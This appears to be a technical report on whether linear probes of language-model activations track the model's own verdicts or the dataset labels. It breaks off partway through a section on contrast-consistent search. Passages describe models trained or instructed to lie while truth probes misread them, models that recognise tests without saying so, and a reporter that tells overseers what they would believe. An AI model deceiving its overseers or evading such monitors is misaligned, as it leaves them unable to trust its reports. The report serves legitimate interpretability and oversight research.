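# Do a language model's internal states predict its verdicts better than dataset labels do?

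## What is being compared: verdicts, dataset labels and readouts

People often use language models to assess whether a statement, a request or an answer is true or false, harmful or harmless, or good or bad. Researchers usually score these assessments against dataset labels. They can also bypass the model's output and train a small classifier on its internal states to find out which assessment those states support.

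A dataset label can differ from language models' verdicts, as it does for one item in BEGIN, a dataset of dialogue replies. The item's source passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply to check is "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labels the item 0, meaning that the passage does not support the reply. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) gave the item to four language models, whose averaged answers put a probability of 0.98 on the opposite label, 1. Two of the researchers then reread the item without seeing the label or the models' answers, and agreed with the models. Across four datasets, the models differed from the stored label on 17.5% to 39.4% of items, and rereading those items overturned between roughly a quarter and three fifths of their labels.

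The 0 is the *dataset label*, the answer recorded for the item. The 1 is the models' *verdict*, the judgment they express in their output. An item where the two differ, like this one, is a *disagreement item*. A *readout*, or probe, is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from the model's internal state. Its prediction would be a third value. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use the word *judgment* only for the assessment inside the model, not for the verdict it outputs. Researchers infer this judgment rather than observe it directly, and a readout is one piece of evidence for it.

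### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes information from earlier tokens and adds its result to every vector. The vector at a given layer and token position is an *activation*, or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and each of its activations holds 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, and anyone fitting a readout has to choose which layers and token positions to use.

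Most researchers read internal states near the end of the prompt, because a token in these models receives information only from the tokens before it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, reads the last token of the user's message at the final layer. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, read the last input token at layer 18 of 32, before the model starts its answer. They found that tokens from the first quarter of a question gave near-random predictions and that early layers did poorly. Whether middle or late layers did better depended on the dataset.

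Jang and colleagues found a similar climb when they read off whether a proposed answer was correct. On the AUROC scale explained below, where 0.5 is chance, their readout scored 0.699 a quarter of the way through the layers, 0.786 halfway and 0.818 at three quarters. At the final layer, the score rose from 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer to 0.812 after the prompt had asked whether that answer was correct.

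*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues against reading a model's internal state only at the last token. In "Boston is in the US.", the claim is complete before the full stop, and the state at the full stop may not encode it. A readout may therefore fail only because it was taken at the wrong token.

### Fitting a linear readout

Let h be the activation for an item at the chosen layer and position, and let y be the item's label, 1 or 0. Researchers usually standardise the activations first: for each of the numbers in h they subtract its mean over the training items and divide by its standard deviation. A linear readout then gives the item a score,

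s(h) = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means "multiply number by number and add up", and b is a constant. The methods differ in how they find w.

The simplest takes the difference of class means:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation of the training items labelled 1, and μ₀ is the average for those labelled 0. An item scores high if its activation lies far in the direction from μ₀ to μ₁. Jang and colleagues use this method, which other papers call a mass-mean or mean-difference probe.

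Logistic regression squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training items and grows when p is far from the label. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a readout with thousands of weights, trained on perhaps a thousand items, could fit the labels perfectly by chance.

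The methods give nearly the same direction when the penalty is very heavy, because the weights then stay near zero, and the sum falls fastest from zero along μ₁ − μ₀. Jang and colleagues tested the effect of loosening the penalty. They fitted logistic readouts on prompts that asked for yes or no, then applied them unchanged to prompts where "B" meant correct and "A" incorrect. With a heavy penalty, the readout scored 0.83 on the first format and 0.81 on the second. With the lightest penalty they tried, it scored 0.79 and 0.62, apparently because it had fitted peculiarities of the yes/no format.

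*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) fits a logistic readout at every layer and gives the usual reason for using a linear probe: it succeeds only if the activations already separate the classes. A more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself, and it isn't always more accurate. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression beat a small neural network at telling true statements from false ones.

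Neither recipe depends on where y comes from. The readout learns to predict the dataset's labels if y is the dataset label, and the model's behaviour if y is a *self-label*, made from the model's own output on the item. Ashok and May used the model's later behaviour as y, so they needed no annotators. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that one of the field's flawed assumptions is that dataset labels accurately reflect what a model knows.

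### AUROC and rank correlation

A readout's raw score is not a probability. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note, a score of 0.5 might reflect an uncertain model or a poor readout. Many studies therefore use measures that depend only on the order of the scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Take six invented statements:

| Statement | Readout score | Verdict | Dataset label |
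|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | true | true |
| B | 1.4 | true | false |
| C | 0.6 | false | true |
| D | 0.3 | true | true |
| E | −0.8 | false | false |
| F | −1.5 | false | false |

Scoring the readout against the verdict means pairing each statement the model accepts (A, B, D) with each one it rejects (C, E, F). The accepted statement has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, all except D and C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. When the readout is scored against the dataset label, the positives are A, C and D. B is now a negative but scores higher than C and D, so the positive statement has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs and the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

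The label can also be used to predict the verdict. It matches the verdict on four of the six statements, and this agreement rate, 0.67, is the *label baseline*. The label's AUROC against the verdict, with ties counted as half, is also 0.67, well below the readout's 0.89. The label's agreement rate and AUROC are equal here because the model accepts as many statements as it rejects. When verdicts are unbalanced, the two can differ, and a fair comparison then needs the same measure for the label and the readout.

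Some verdicts are scores rather than yes or no, and for those a rank correlation does the same job. Spearman's version ranks the items once by readout and once by verdict, takes the difference d between each item's two ranks, and computes, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a model's scores rank five tasks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the readout ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Pearson correlation compares the values themselves instead of their ranks.

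### Labels made from the model's own output

The self-label that takes the least compute is a one-token answer. The researcher asks for "A" if a statement is correct and "B" if it is not, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), which gives a graded verdict. But this fraction can be calculated even when the model was about to write something else. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked small models which of two responses was better. For three Qwen3 models, the most likely first token was not a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, the choice of response based on letter probabilities reversed 90% of the time when the responses swapped places, compared with 48% when the model wrote its answer out. Nearly all the reversals came from picking whichever response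 came first. Even when the first token was a verdict, a model reasoned its way to the other letter on up to 5.5% of pairs.

A frontier model's "yes" endorses a proposition, but it is also a particular word, and often the option printed first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured these pulls separately in ten models across a set of moral dilemmas, on a scale where 1 is the largest pull possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no", whatever "no" meant. GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning effort had almost no pull towards either word, but a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever symbol expressed it.

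A model's action, most often a refusal, can also serve as a self-label. The noise in these labels comes from sampling and from how the responses are classified. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts produced more than one kind of response. Two judge models sorted the responses into refusal, partial help and compliance. They agreed on 89.1% of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

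Taking the majority verdict over repeated samples is a partial remedy. In Larsen's data, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority 92.5% of the time. But the majority doesn't show how close the vote was. *CompOrca* (2026) had a model vote five times on whether a response complied with its request. Unanimous votes matched human labels on 97.2% of items, but when two of the five votes were for noncompliance, the majority matched human labels on only 39.5%. On such items the model has no settled verdict for a readout to predict, so it makes more sense to keep the vote share or drop the item.

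For preferences, researchers can fit a utility to many choices. In the method of *Utility Engineering* (2025), the model chooses between pairs of outcomes, and each outcome i gets a bell curve of utility with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The chance that the model picks i over j is then

P(i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the fit looks for the values that best account for the recorded choices. Pooling many choices averages out much of the noise in any one of them, especially if the order of the options is random, as it is in the experiments of Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. The result still depends somewhat on which options were in the pool. When Gilg and colleagues removed one source of tasks at a time and refitted, the new utilities correlated with the old at 0.93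 to 0.99. A well-fitted utility may also say little about conduct outside the choice task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fitted rankings predicted more than 85% of the choices held back for testing, yet there was a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour when good work would earn a preferred outcome.

The last kind is a statement in the model's written reasoning, such as a remark that the prompt looks like a test. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so these remarks can undercount recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two releases of Anthropic's Claude. When testers asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test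 unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so counting only the remarks would suggest that the newer model noticed less. Scoring the remarks also requires deciding what counts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a rubric that gives its top score only when a model changes its answer because it suspects a test with one that requires only explicit awareness.

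### Labels that come with the dataset

Exam-style benchmarks take their labels from an answer key, which can contain errors. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors. Its own audit of 15 benchmark sets removed 5.3% of the items. Harder tests can have more errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) sorted the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam into 668 that were sound as written, 1,143 that needed revision and 689 that remain uncertain. Even when the key is correct, the grader can mark a right answer wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the expected answer is "4". With strong models, these faults can far outnumber the real mistakes. An audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026)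 traced 148 of 152 cases from public physics benchmarks to the benchmark or the grader, and four to the model.

Other labels come from annotators, often by majority vote. Nahum and colleagues compared this with a strict rule that marks a text inconsistent if any annotator objects, and the same three annotators' answers can produce opposite labels under the two rules. On harm, there may be no agreed answer. The two annotators in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) did not always agree, and labels for the prompts alone matched one annotator's labels for the whole exchange in only 61% of cases and the other's in only 57%.

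The crudest way to label a prompt is by its source. Every prompt from a collection of attacks counts as malicious, and every prompt from an archive of office email counts as benign. Fomin pooled 18 datasets labelled this way, 11 of which contain only one class. A readout reached an AUROC of 0.996 on new prompts from its training datasets but 0.912 on other datasets, because it had partly learned to recognise the datasets themselves. Source labels are also wrong for some individual prompts. Donnelly and colleagues point out that ordinary users sometimes test a model with jailbreaks, and that a model may treat a benchmark question as an everyday request.

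### Two questions

This report compares how well the dataset label and a readout of the activations predict the model's verdict on a new item, and whether the result changes when the readout is trained on self-labels instead of human ones. Most of the evidence comes from items where the verdict and label disagree, since they are identical on the rest. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) shows how easily the two can become the same target. It uses a model's hidden states to predict both whether a program is correct and whether the model's verdict on the program is correct. One of its verdict probes is trained only on programs that the model judged accurately, where the verdict and the recorded result are identical by construction.

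The other question is what a mismatch between a verdict and a dataset label shows. Suppose someone fitted a readout to one of the models that accepted the sentence about Clinton. If the readout also gave 1, that would be some evidence that the verdict reflected the model's judgment, though not that the dataset was wrong. A 0 would be harder to interpret, because the model's output might not reflect its judgment, or the readout might have learned the annotators' habits from its training labels.

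## When a readout tracks the model and when it tracks the label

A language model's verdicts usually match most of a dataset's labels. If they match on 85% of items, a readout that learned only the labels would predict 85% of the verdicts, so high accuracy cannot show whether a readout tracks the verdicts or the labels.

The two kinds of training label also produce similar readouts. Write the label y and the verdict v as +1 or −1, and suppose that each activation is

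h = y·a + v·b + noise

where a is the direction in which the labelled property shows up and b is the direction in which the verdict does. Suppose also that verdict and label agree on 85% of items and that each is positive half the time. The verdict then averages +0.7 over the items labelled +1 and −0.7 over the rest, so the difference of class means is 2a + 1.4b for a readout trained on labels. By the same reasoning it is 1.4a + 2b for a readout trained on verdicts. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two readouts is 0.94, where 1 would mean the same direction.

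### An identity for disagreement items

Take two disagreement items, one that the model accepts against the label and one that it rejects against the label. The AUROC for the verdict is the share of such pairs in which the accepted item has the higher score. The AUROC for the label is the share in which the rejected item does. One or the other must happen, and a tie counts as half for each, so on disagreement items

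AUROC(label) = 1 − AUROC(verdict)

In the six-statement table above, the model's verdict and the label disagreed on B and C. The model accepted B, which scored 1.4, and rejected C, which scored 0.6. On this pair, the AUROC is 1 for the verdict and 0 for the label, compared with 0.89 and 0.78 over all six statements. The identity applies only when both kinds of disagreement occur. If a model refuses some harmless requests but never accepts a harmful one, there are no pairs to compare, and a researcher can only count how often the readout falls on each side.

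Researchers should train readouts on all the items and test them on the items where the label and the verdict disagree. If they trained only on disagreement items, every label would be the opposite of the verdict, so a readout trained on labels would be the one trained on verdicts with its sign reversed. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *Masked by Consensus*, which used other models' activations as a baseline. They expected lower scores on questions where two models differed, because models tend to be less certain there, and the scores were much lower. A readout may therefore score near 0.5 on disagreement items because the verdicts themselves were close to random.

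Another way to rule out the label's influence is to test only on requests that share the same label. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a readout on the last token of the prompt to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would respond safely, as judged by other models. It reached an AUROC of 0.983 over all requests and 0.973 over the harmful ones alone. The harmful requests all have the same harm label, so the label alone would score 0.5 on them.

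### Beating the label and siding with the model

Suppose that verdict and label agree on 850 of 1,000 items, and that a readout gives these results:

| Items | Number | Readout matches verdict | Readout matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and label agree | 850 | 816 | 816 |
| Verdict and label differ | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| All | 1,000 | 861 | 921 |

The readout correctly predicts the model's verdict on 861 items and the label does so on 850, so the readout beats the label baseline. But the readout matches the label on 921 items, and when the label and the verdict differ, it matches the label 70% of the time.

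Beating the label baseline and tracking the model rather than the label are therefore separate claims with separate thresholds. Let m be the number of agreement items that the readout gets wrong, and k the number of disagreement items on which it matches the verdict. Compared with the label, the readout loses m items and gains k, so it beats the baseline when k > m. It tracks the model rather than the label when k is more than half of the disagreement items. Here m is 34 and half the disagreement items is 75, so for any k from 35 to 74 the readout beats the baseline but matches the label more often than it matches the verdict.

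The first threshold falls as the readout makes fewer errors on the agreement items. With only five errors there, matching the verdict on six of the 150 disagreement items would be enough. A readout can also match the verdicts more often than it matches the labels, yet predict the verdicts less well than the labels do. If it got 100 agreement items wrong but matched the verdict on 90 of the 150 disagreement items, it would match 840 verdicts and 810 labels, while the labels would match 850 verdicts.

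If the readout were a copy of the label with the same 4% error rate everywhere, it would have matched the verdict on about six disagreement items, not 45. Either the readout carries some information about the verdict, or the disagreement items are harder for it to classify.

### Training where verdict and label agree

A readout trained on labels can end up tracking the model's verdicts instead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer maths questions and questions about film actors. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, picked one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept only the pairs for which both verdicts were confident, then fitted a difference-of-means readout to the correctness labels, using the activation at the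 end of the answer, before the model was asked about its belief.

Lu tested each readout on the subject it had not seen, using only answers where the model's verdict conflicted with the label. In all eight tests, the readout tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers the model rejected. The AUROC for the verdict ranged from 0.567 to 0.874. Because the label is the opposite of the verdict on these answers, the AUROC for the label is one minus that for the verdict, so it ranged from 0.126 to 0.433.

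Lu's algebra shows how this can happen. If a readout learns only from items where verdict and label agree, its direction is w = 2(a + b), in the notation above. On the disagreement items, the average activation is b − a when the model endorses the answer and a − b when it rejects it. The difference between their average scores is

w · (b − a) − w · (a − b) = 4(‖b‖² − ‖a‖²)

The readout therefore tracks the model's verdict if the activations encode the verdict more strongly than the dataset label, whatever the readout's training labels were called. Lu's items come from questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, so the study doesn't show how often the verdict and the label conflict in ordinary use.

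Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns a fresh pair of letters to the two values, so that no letter always means 1. The readout is trained on ally trials, where the true bit and the required answer are identical, so it could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the two are opposites, so the readout's AUROCs for the bit and the answer add up to one.

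Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a truth readout trained on ally trials then scored an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, across three training runs. A second readout, trained on both kinds of trial with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. The first readout had ranked rival trials by the required answer, with an AUROC of 0.994. The second readout had about 700 training examples and the first about 350, so separating the true bit from the required answer may not account for the whole improvement.

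Aliasing makes such a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two other models in the study learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. Readouts trained on these models' ally trials still ranked their rival trials by the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Jayabahu also tested Llama-3.1-8B, instructing it to lie instead of training it to, with 15 differently worded system prompts. A readout trained on one prompt and applied unchanged to the other 14 scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials, where the truth and the required answer differ. New readouts trained on each prompt's own ally trials, where the two agree, scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. For one prompt, the old and new readouts both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the old one scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080. Perfect accuracy on ally trials therefore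 did not show how a readout would score on rival trials.

Because the game's prompt states the bit, the successful readout may have found a stored copy instead of anything the model worked out. To test this, Jayabahu used a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, the stated bit was readable by layer 4, while the readout for the inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, which counts against simple copying. However, no model lied reliably in this version, so the result from the trained Gemma has not been tested on inferred facts.

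### Circularity at the last state

A model computes the first token of its answer from the final-layer activation at the last position of the prompt. The output layer holds a vector u for every token in the vocabulary, and for two possible answers it gives

log [ p(yes) / p(no) ] = (u_yes − u_no) · norm(h)

where norm rescales the activation. This is already a linear readout, and when the verdict is whichever of the two words is more probable, it predicts the verdict perfectly. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, who also apply the disagreement identity to pairs of models, draw the consequence for refusals: the decision has to be readable at that position in the last layer. A trained readout that predicts verdicts from there may have done no more than rediscover the output layer.

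The same problem can arise in the middle of a model's written reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines readouts taken just before a model mentions one of the candidate answers. On two benchmarks, the candidate the model was about to name was a strong alternative explanation for the readout's results. On MMLU questions, the final answer was the dominant explanation. The paper recommends training a second readout to predict the next mention and checking that the first still adds information beyond the second.

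One remedy is to read an earlier position. Jang and colleagues fitted a readout at the end of a proposed answer, where it scored 0.741. It scored 0.730 when they applied it unchanged just before the verdict, so most of what it read was present before the request for a verdict. An early readout can still detect a decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict, before a model had generated anything, and in some cases before its first token of reasoning, whether it would call a tool. This avoids the circularity described above because the model still had text to generate before it acted.

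Reading from earlier layers also helps. Jang and colleagues compared the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" with its negated form, "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" Negation barely changed their readout's score halfway through the layers, but lowered it from 0.813 to 0.632 nine tenths of the way through, because the later layers mix the judgment with the word that will express it.

Changing the instructions makes use of this difference. After negation, the same judgment calls for the opposite word, so a readout that has learned the word will fail. Jang and colleagues went further and removed the part of the readout that depends on the instructions. They recorded activations for the same item under pairs of instructions, took the differences, and found the few directions, typically eight, along which these differences were largest. With those directions as the columns of a matrix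 E, the corrected readout is

w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

At the final layer, negation lowered the original readout's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.650, while the corrected readout scored 0.802. The researchers also trained a readout on the model's own answers to the ordinary question and tested it on activations from the negated question. On items where the model contradicted itself across the two questions, the corrected readout predicted the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. AUROCs for opposed verdicts sum to 1, so its AUROC for the verdict under negation was 0.047.

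The model's own answer probability is a useful baseline for a readout when it does not directly determine the target, such as a verdict the model reaches after reasoning or whether its answer will prove correct. It is not a useful baseline for a one-word verdict that it does determine, because no readout can predict that verdict better. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses hidden states to predict which families of physics problems will expose a model's sensitivity to shortcuts. The readout's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a text-only baseline, but only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's output probabilities are. The 95% interval for the second difference was −0.074 to +0.141.

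### Gains without new information

A readout of activations and answer probability together can do better than one of answer probability alone even when the activations contain nothing that the output lacks. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how often it would be wrong to infer extra information from such an improvement. They studied image classifiers instead of language models, and the internal states they used were routing signals, such as the weights that determine which parts of a network process an image.

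One experiment kept the real confidence values and routing signals from six classifiers but replaced the record of right and wrong answers with random draws whose probabilities depended only on the model's confidence. Routing signals therefore couldn't improve on confidence in predicting the new record, and any reported gain was false. With confidence alone as the description of the output, readouts that used a small neural network still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests. Including tests with three fuller descriptions of the output, they showed a gain in 528 of 1,920. Linear readouts showed no gains.

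A default setting caused the false gains. The software kept whichever version of the readout had the best accuracy on a validation set, but the researchers compared readouts by the quality of their probabilities, mainly with log loss, the sum that logistic regression minimises. On average, the software kept the confidence-only readout from the 18th pass through the training data and the readout with routing from the 37th, so the confidence-only baseline was undertrained. When Liang and colleagues picked versions from the same training runs by log loss, false gains fell from 50 of 120 tests to none. In a second implementation, where random numbers replaced the routing signals, they fell from 80 of 120 to none.

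The repaired test also rarely detected small effects. When the researchers planted a real signal worth about 0.005 nats of log loss (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), the repaired test missed it in all 20 attempts in each of two settings. A conditional permutation test found it in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. That test reassigns routing signals among images while preserving their estimated relation to the outputs, refits the readout each time, and checks whether the true assignment does unusually well. Failing to find a gain is therefore weak evidence that there is none, unless the researchers have shown that their test could have found one.

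Linear readouts avoided the problem in this experiment, but they can also improve when given an input that adds no information. In a small example from Liang and colleagues, an output O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the chance that the answer is correct is 0.73 when O is −1 or 1, and 0.5 when O is 0. The probability predicted by a logistic readout of O can only rise or fall steadily as O increases, so the readout does best by ignoring O. Adding O² as a second input lowers its log loss by 0.0257 nats, although O already determines O². Activations could likewise improve a readout by supplying a transformed copy of the answer probability. A yes-or-no dataset label avoids this particular error because a logistic readout can assign any probability to each of the label's two values.

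### Text-only baselines, shuffled labels and splits

A readout may partly rely on information that any classifier could get from the item's wording. The usual text-only baseline is TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that appear in few texts. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) classifies descriptions of ten emotions. Guessing gives 10.0% accuracy, the TF-IDF classifier 54.6% and the best readout of activations 63.6%, so the activations add nine points. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares activations with TF-IDF before and after a model reasons about whether to intervene. Activations do modestly better before the reasoning and much better after it. This suggests that the model reached much of its decision while reasoning and that the prompt alone did not reveal it.

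Li and colleagues found that even a cruder feature, response length alone, reached an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama in one scenario. Their readouts' advantage also depended heavily on the baseline. In another scenario, the readouts beat a refusal-phrase detector by about 0.4 AUROC. At predicting behaviour, they were 0.010 behind the best of five safety-judge models, which the researchers picked after seeing the results.

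Surface differences between classes can also inflate the score of a readout that has learned nothing relevant. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a test set for readouts of whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. The two classes are synthetic multiple-choice questions and real user requests. A direction built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

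Refitting a readout on shuffled labels tests whether the procedure can produce a good score when the labels carry no information. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fits readouts with 8,192 inputs to only 100 examples, so they can easily fit perfectly by chance. The study therefore scores them on held-out examples, then shuffles the labels and repeats the entire procedure 200 times per layer. The score with the true labels has to beat all the shuffled scores. A single shuffle can be misleading. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), one shuffled-label readout reached an AUROC of 0.631 by luck or by some quirk of the data. Choosing the best of many layers on the test set also inflates scores, so *Why2Speak* chooses its layers within the training data.

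Held-out items also have to be new in content. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses a dataset that stores each example as two nearly identical rows with opposite labels. When a random split put one row in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, because each test row resembled a training row with the opposite label. Keeping both rows in the same set raised accuracy to 0.56. In most datasets, near-copies share a label, so separating them inflates the score. Li and colleagues found that, in their earlier runs, requests recurred across the training and test sets and the item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels. They fixed both faults before obtaining the 0.983 reported above.

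### Whether the model uses the direction

A readout may predict the verdict from information that the model doesn't use to produce it. To test for this, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether the verdict changes.

The simplest intervention removes the readout's direction by subtracting each activation's component along w. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this with a truth direction at layer 20 and finds that the model's behaviour changes on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% when random features are removed. The model was evidently sensitive to the direction, but its unchanged behaviour on the other 81.9% of statements doesn't show that it would have behaved the same way without information about truth.

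*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why removing a readout's direction may not remove the fact it reads. Suppose an activation stores the same fact twice, as h = (y, y), and the readout uses the first number. Removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new readout can recover the fact from the second number. The model's performance collapses if it relies on the first number and doesn't change if it relies on the second, but the activation still contains the fact in both cases. Jiang found this in small networks trained on simple tasks. One network, which tracked the depth of nested brackets, lost close to a third of its task accuracy when the direction was removed, yet a refitted readout was still perfect.

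Jiang's remedy is to remove a direction, fit a new readout, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear readout beats chance. Removing all these directions tests whether the model's performance depends on the information, at least in linear form. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage comes from removing directions in general. In two small pretrained models, the full removal reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, and the random removal reduced it by less than 3%.

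Interventions need testing on held-out data as much as readouts do. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found that the effect of removing a direction disappeared when the direction was fitted on one half of the data and tested on the other. The method of intervention also matters. Li and colleagues compared three standard methods on four model families, and in every family, which effects were largest depended on the method.

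Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations instead of removing it. Esakkiraja and colleagues changed models' decisions about whether to call a tool this way in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The most accurate readout isn't necessarily the most effective for steering. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, a trained readout separated two kinds of reasoning step in Llama-3.1-70B with an AUROC of 1.000. But the model still made 1.235 tool calls on average when steered with it, compared with 0.235 when steered with a plain difference of means. In a model instructed to lie, Jayabahu likewise found that the readout that ranked the truth correctly on both kinds of trial influenced the answers less than the one trained only on allies.

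A direction might change the verdict simply by making a particular word more likely. Jang and colleagues checked this by steering under several answer formats and measuring the change in the logits, the raw scores behind the output probabilities. Adding one unit of their readout's direction raised the logit of the answer meaning "correct" relative to the answer meaning "incorrect" by 2.39 when the answers were yes and no, by 1.30 when "A" meant correct, and by 0.46 when "B" did. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect. Because the direction still favoured "correct" when the letters were swapped, it carried more than a preference for one word, though the weaker effect with "B" may mean that part of it favoured the letter A.

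## Truth: what is so and what the model takes to be so

Researchers who train a readout on statements labelled true or false usually want it to detect falsehoods or to measure what the model believes. The training labels don't distinguish between these when the model's judgments match the labels. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, and a capable model and any annotator would call it true. A readout trained on such statements could have learned to track the truth, the model's judgment or what people would say.

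### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check its answers. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief could fool them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The AI might have worked out that the diamond was gone, so the diamond's owners would like to train a reporter, a second system that reads the AI's internal state and answers their questions.

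People can label only the cases they can judge, so the reporter is trained on cases where the human assessment is right. On those cases, a reporter that translates the AI's knowledge gives the same answers as a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude. Both get a perfect training score. But when the thief holds up the picture, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

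Jayabahu built the same aliasing into the game with allies and rivals, where the required answer played the role that human opinion plays here. The worry applies to a linear readout only if the model's activations already encode human opinion, at least as accessibly as they encode the model's own assessment, because a weighted sum cannot compute what a person would conclude. That is plausible for a system trained to predict text that people wrote.

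### Contrast-consistent search

An early response was to drop the labels. Burns and colleagues did this in 2022 with *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS. The researcher writes an affirmed and a denied version of each statement, and the readout p turns their activations, x⁺ and x⁻, into probabilities. As Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, set it out, CCS looks for the readout that minimises the average over all pairs of

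[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term stops the readout from giving 0.5 to everything. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss unchanged, so the method finds a direction, but researchers need some labelled examples to determine which end corresponds to true statements.

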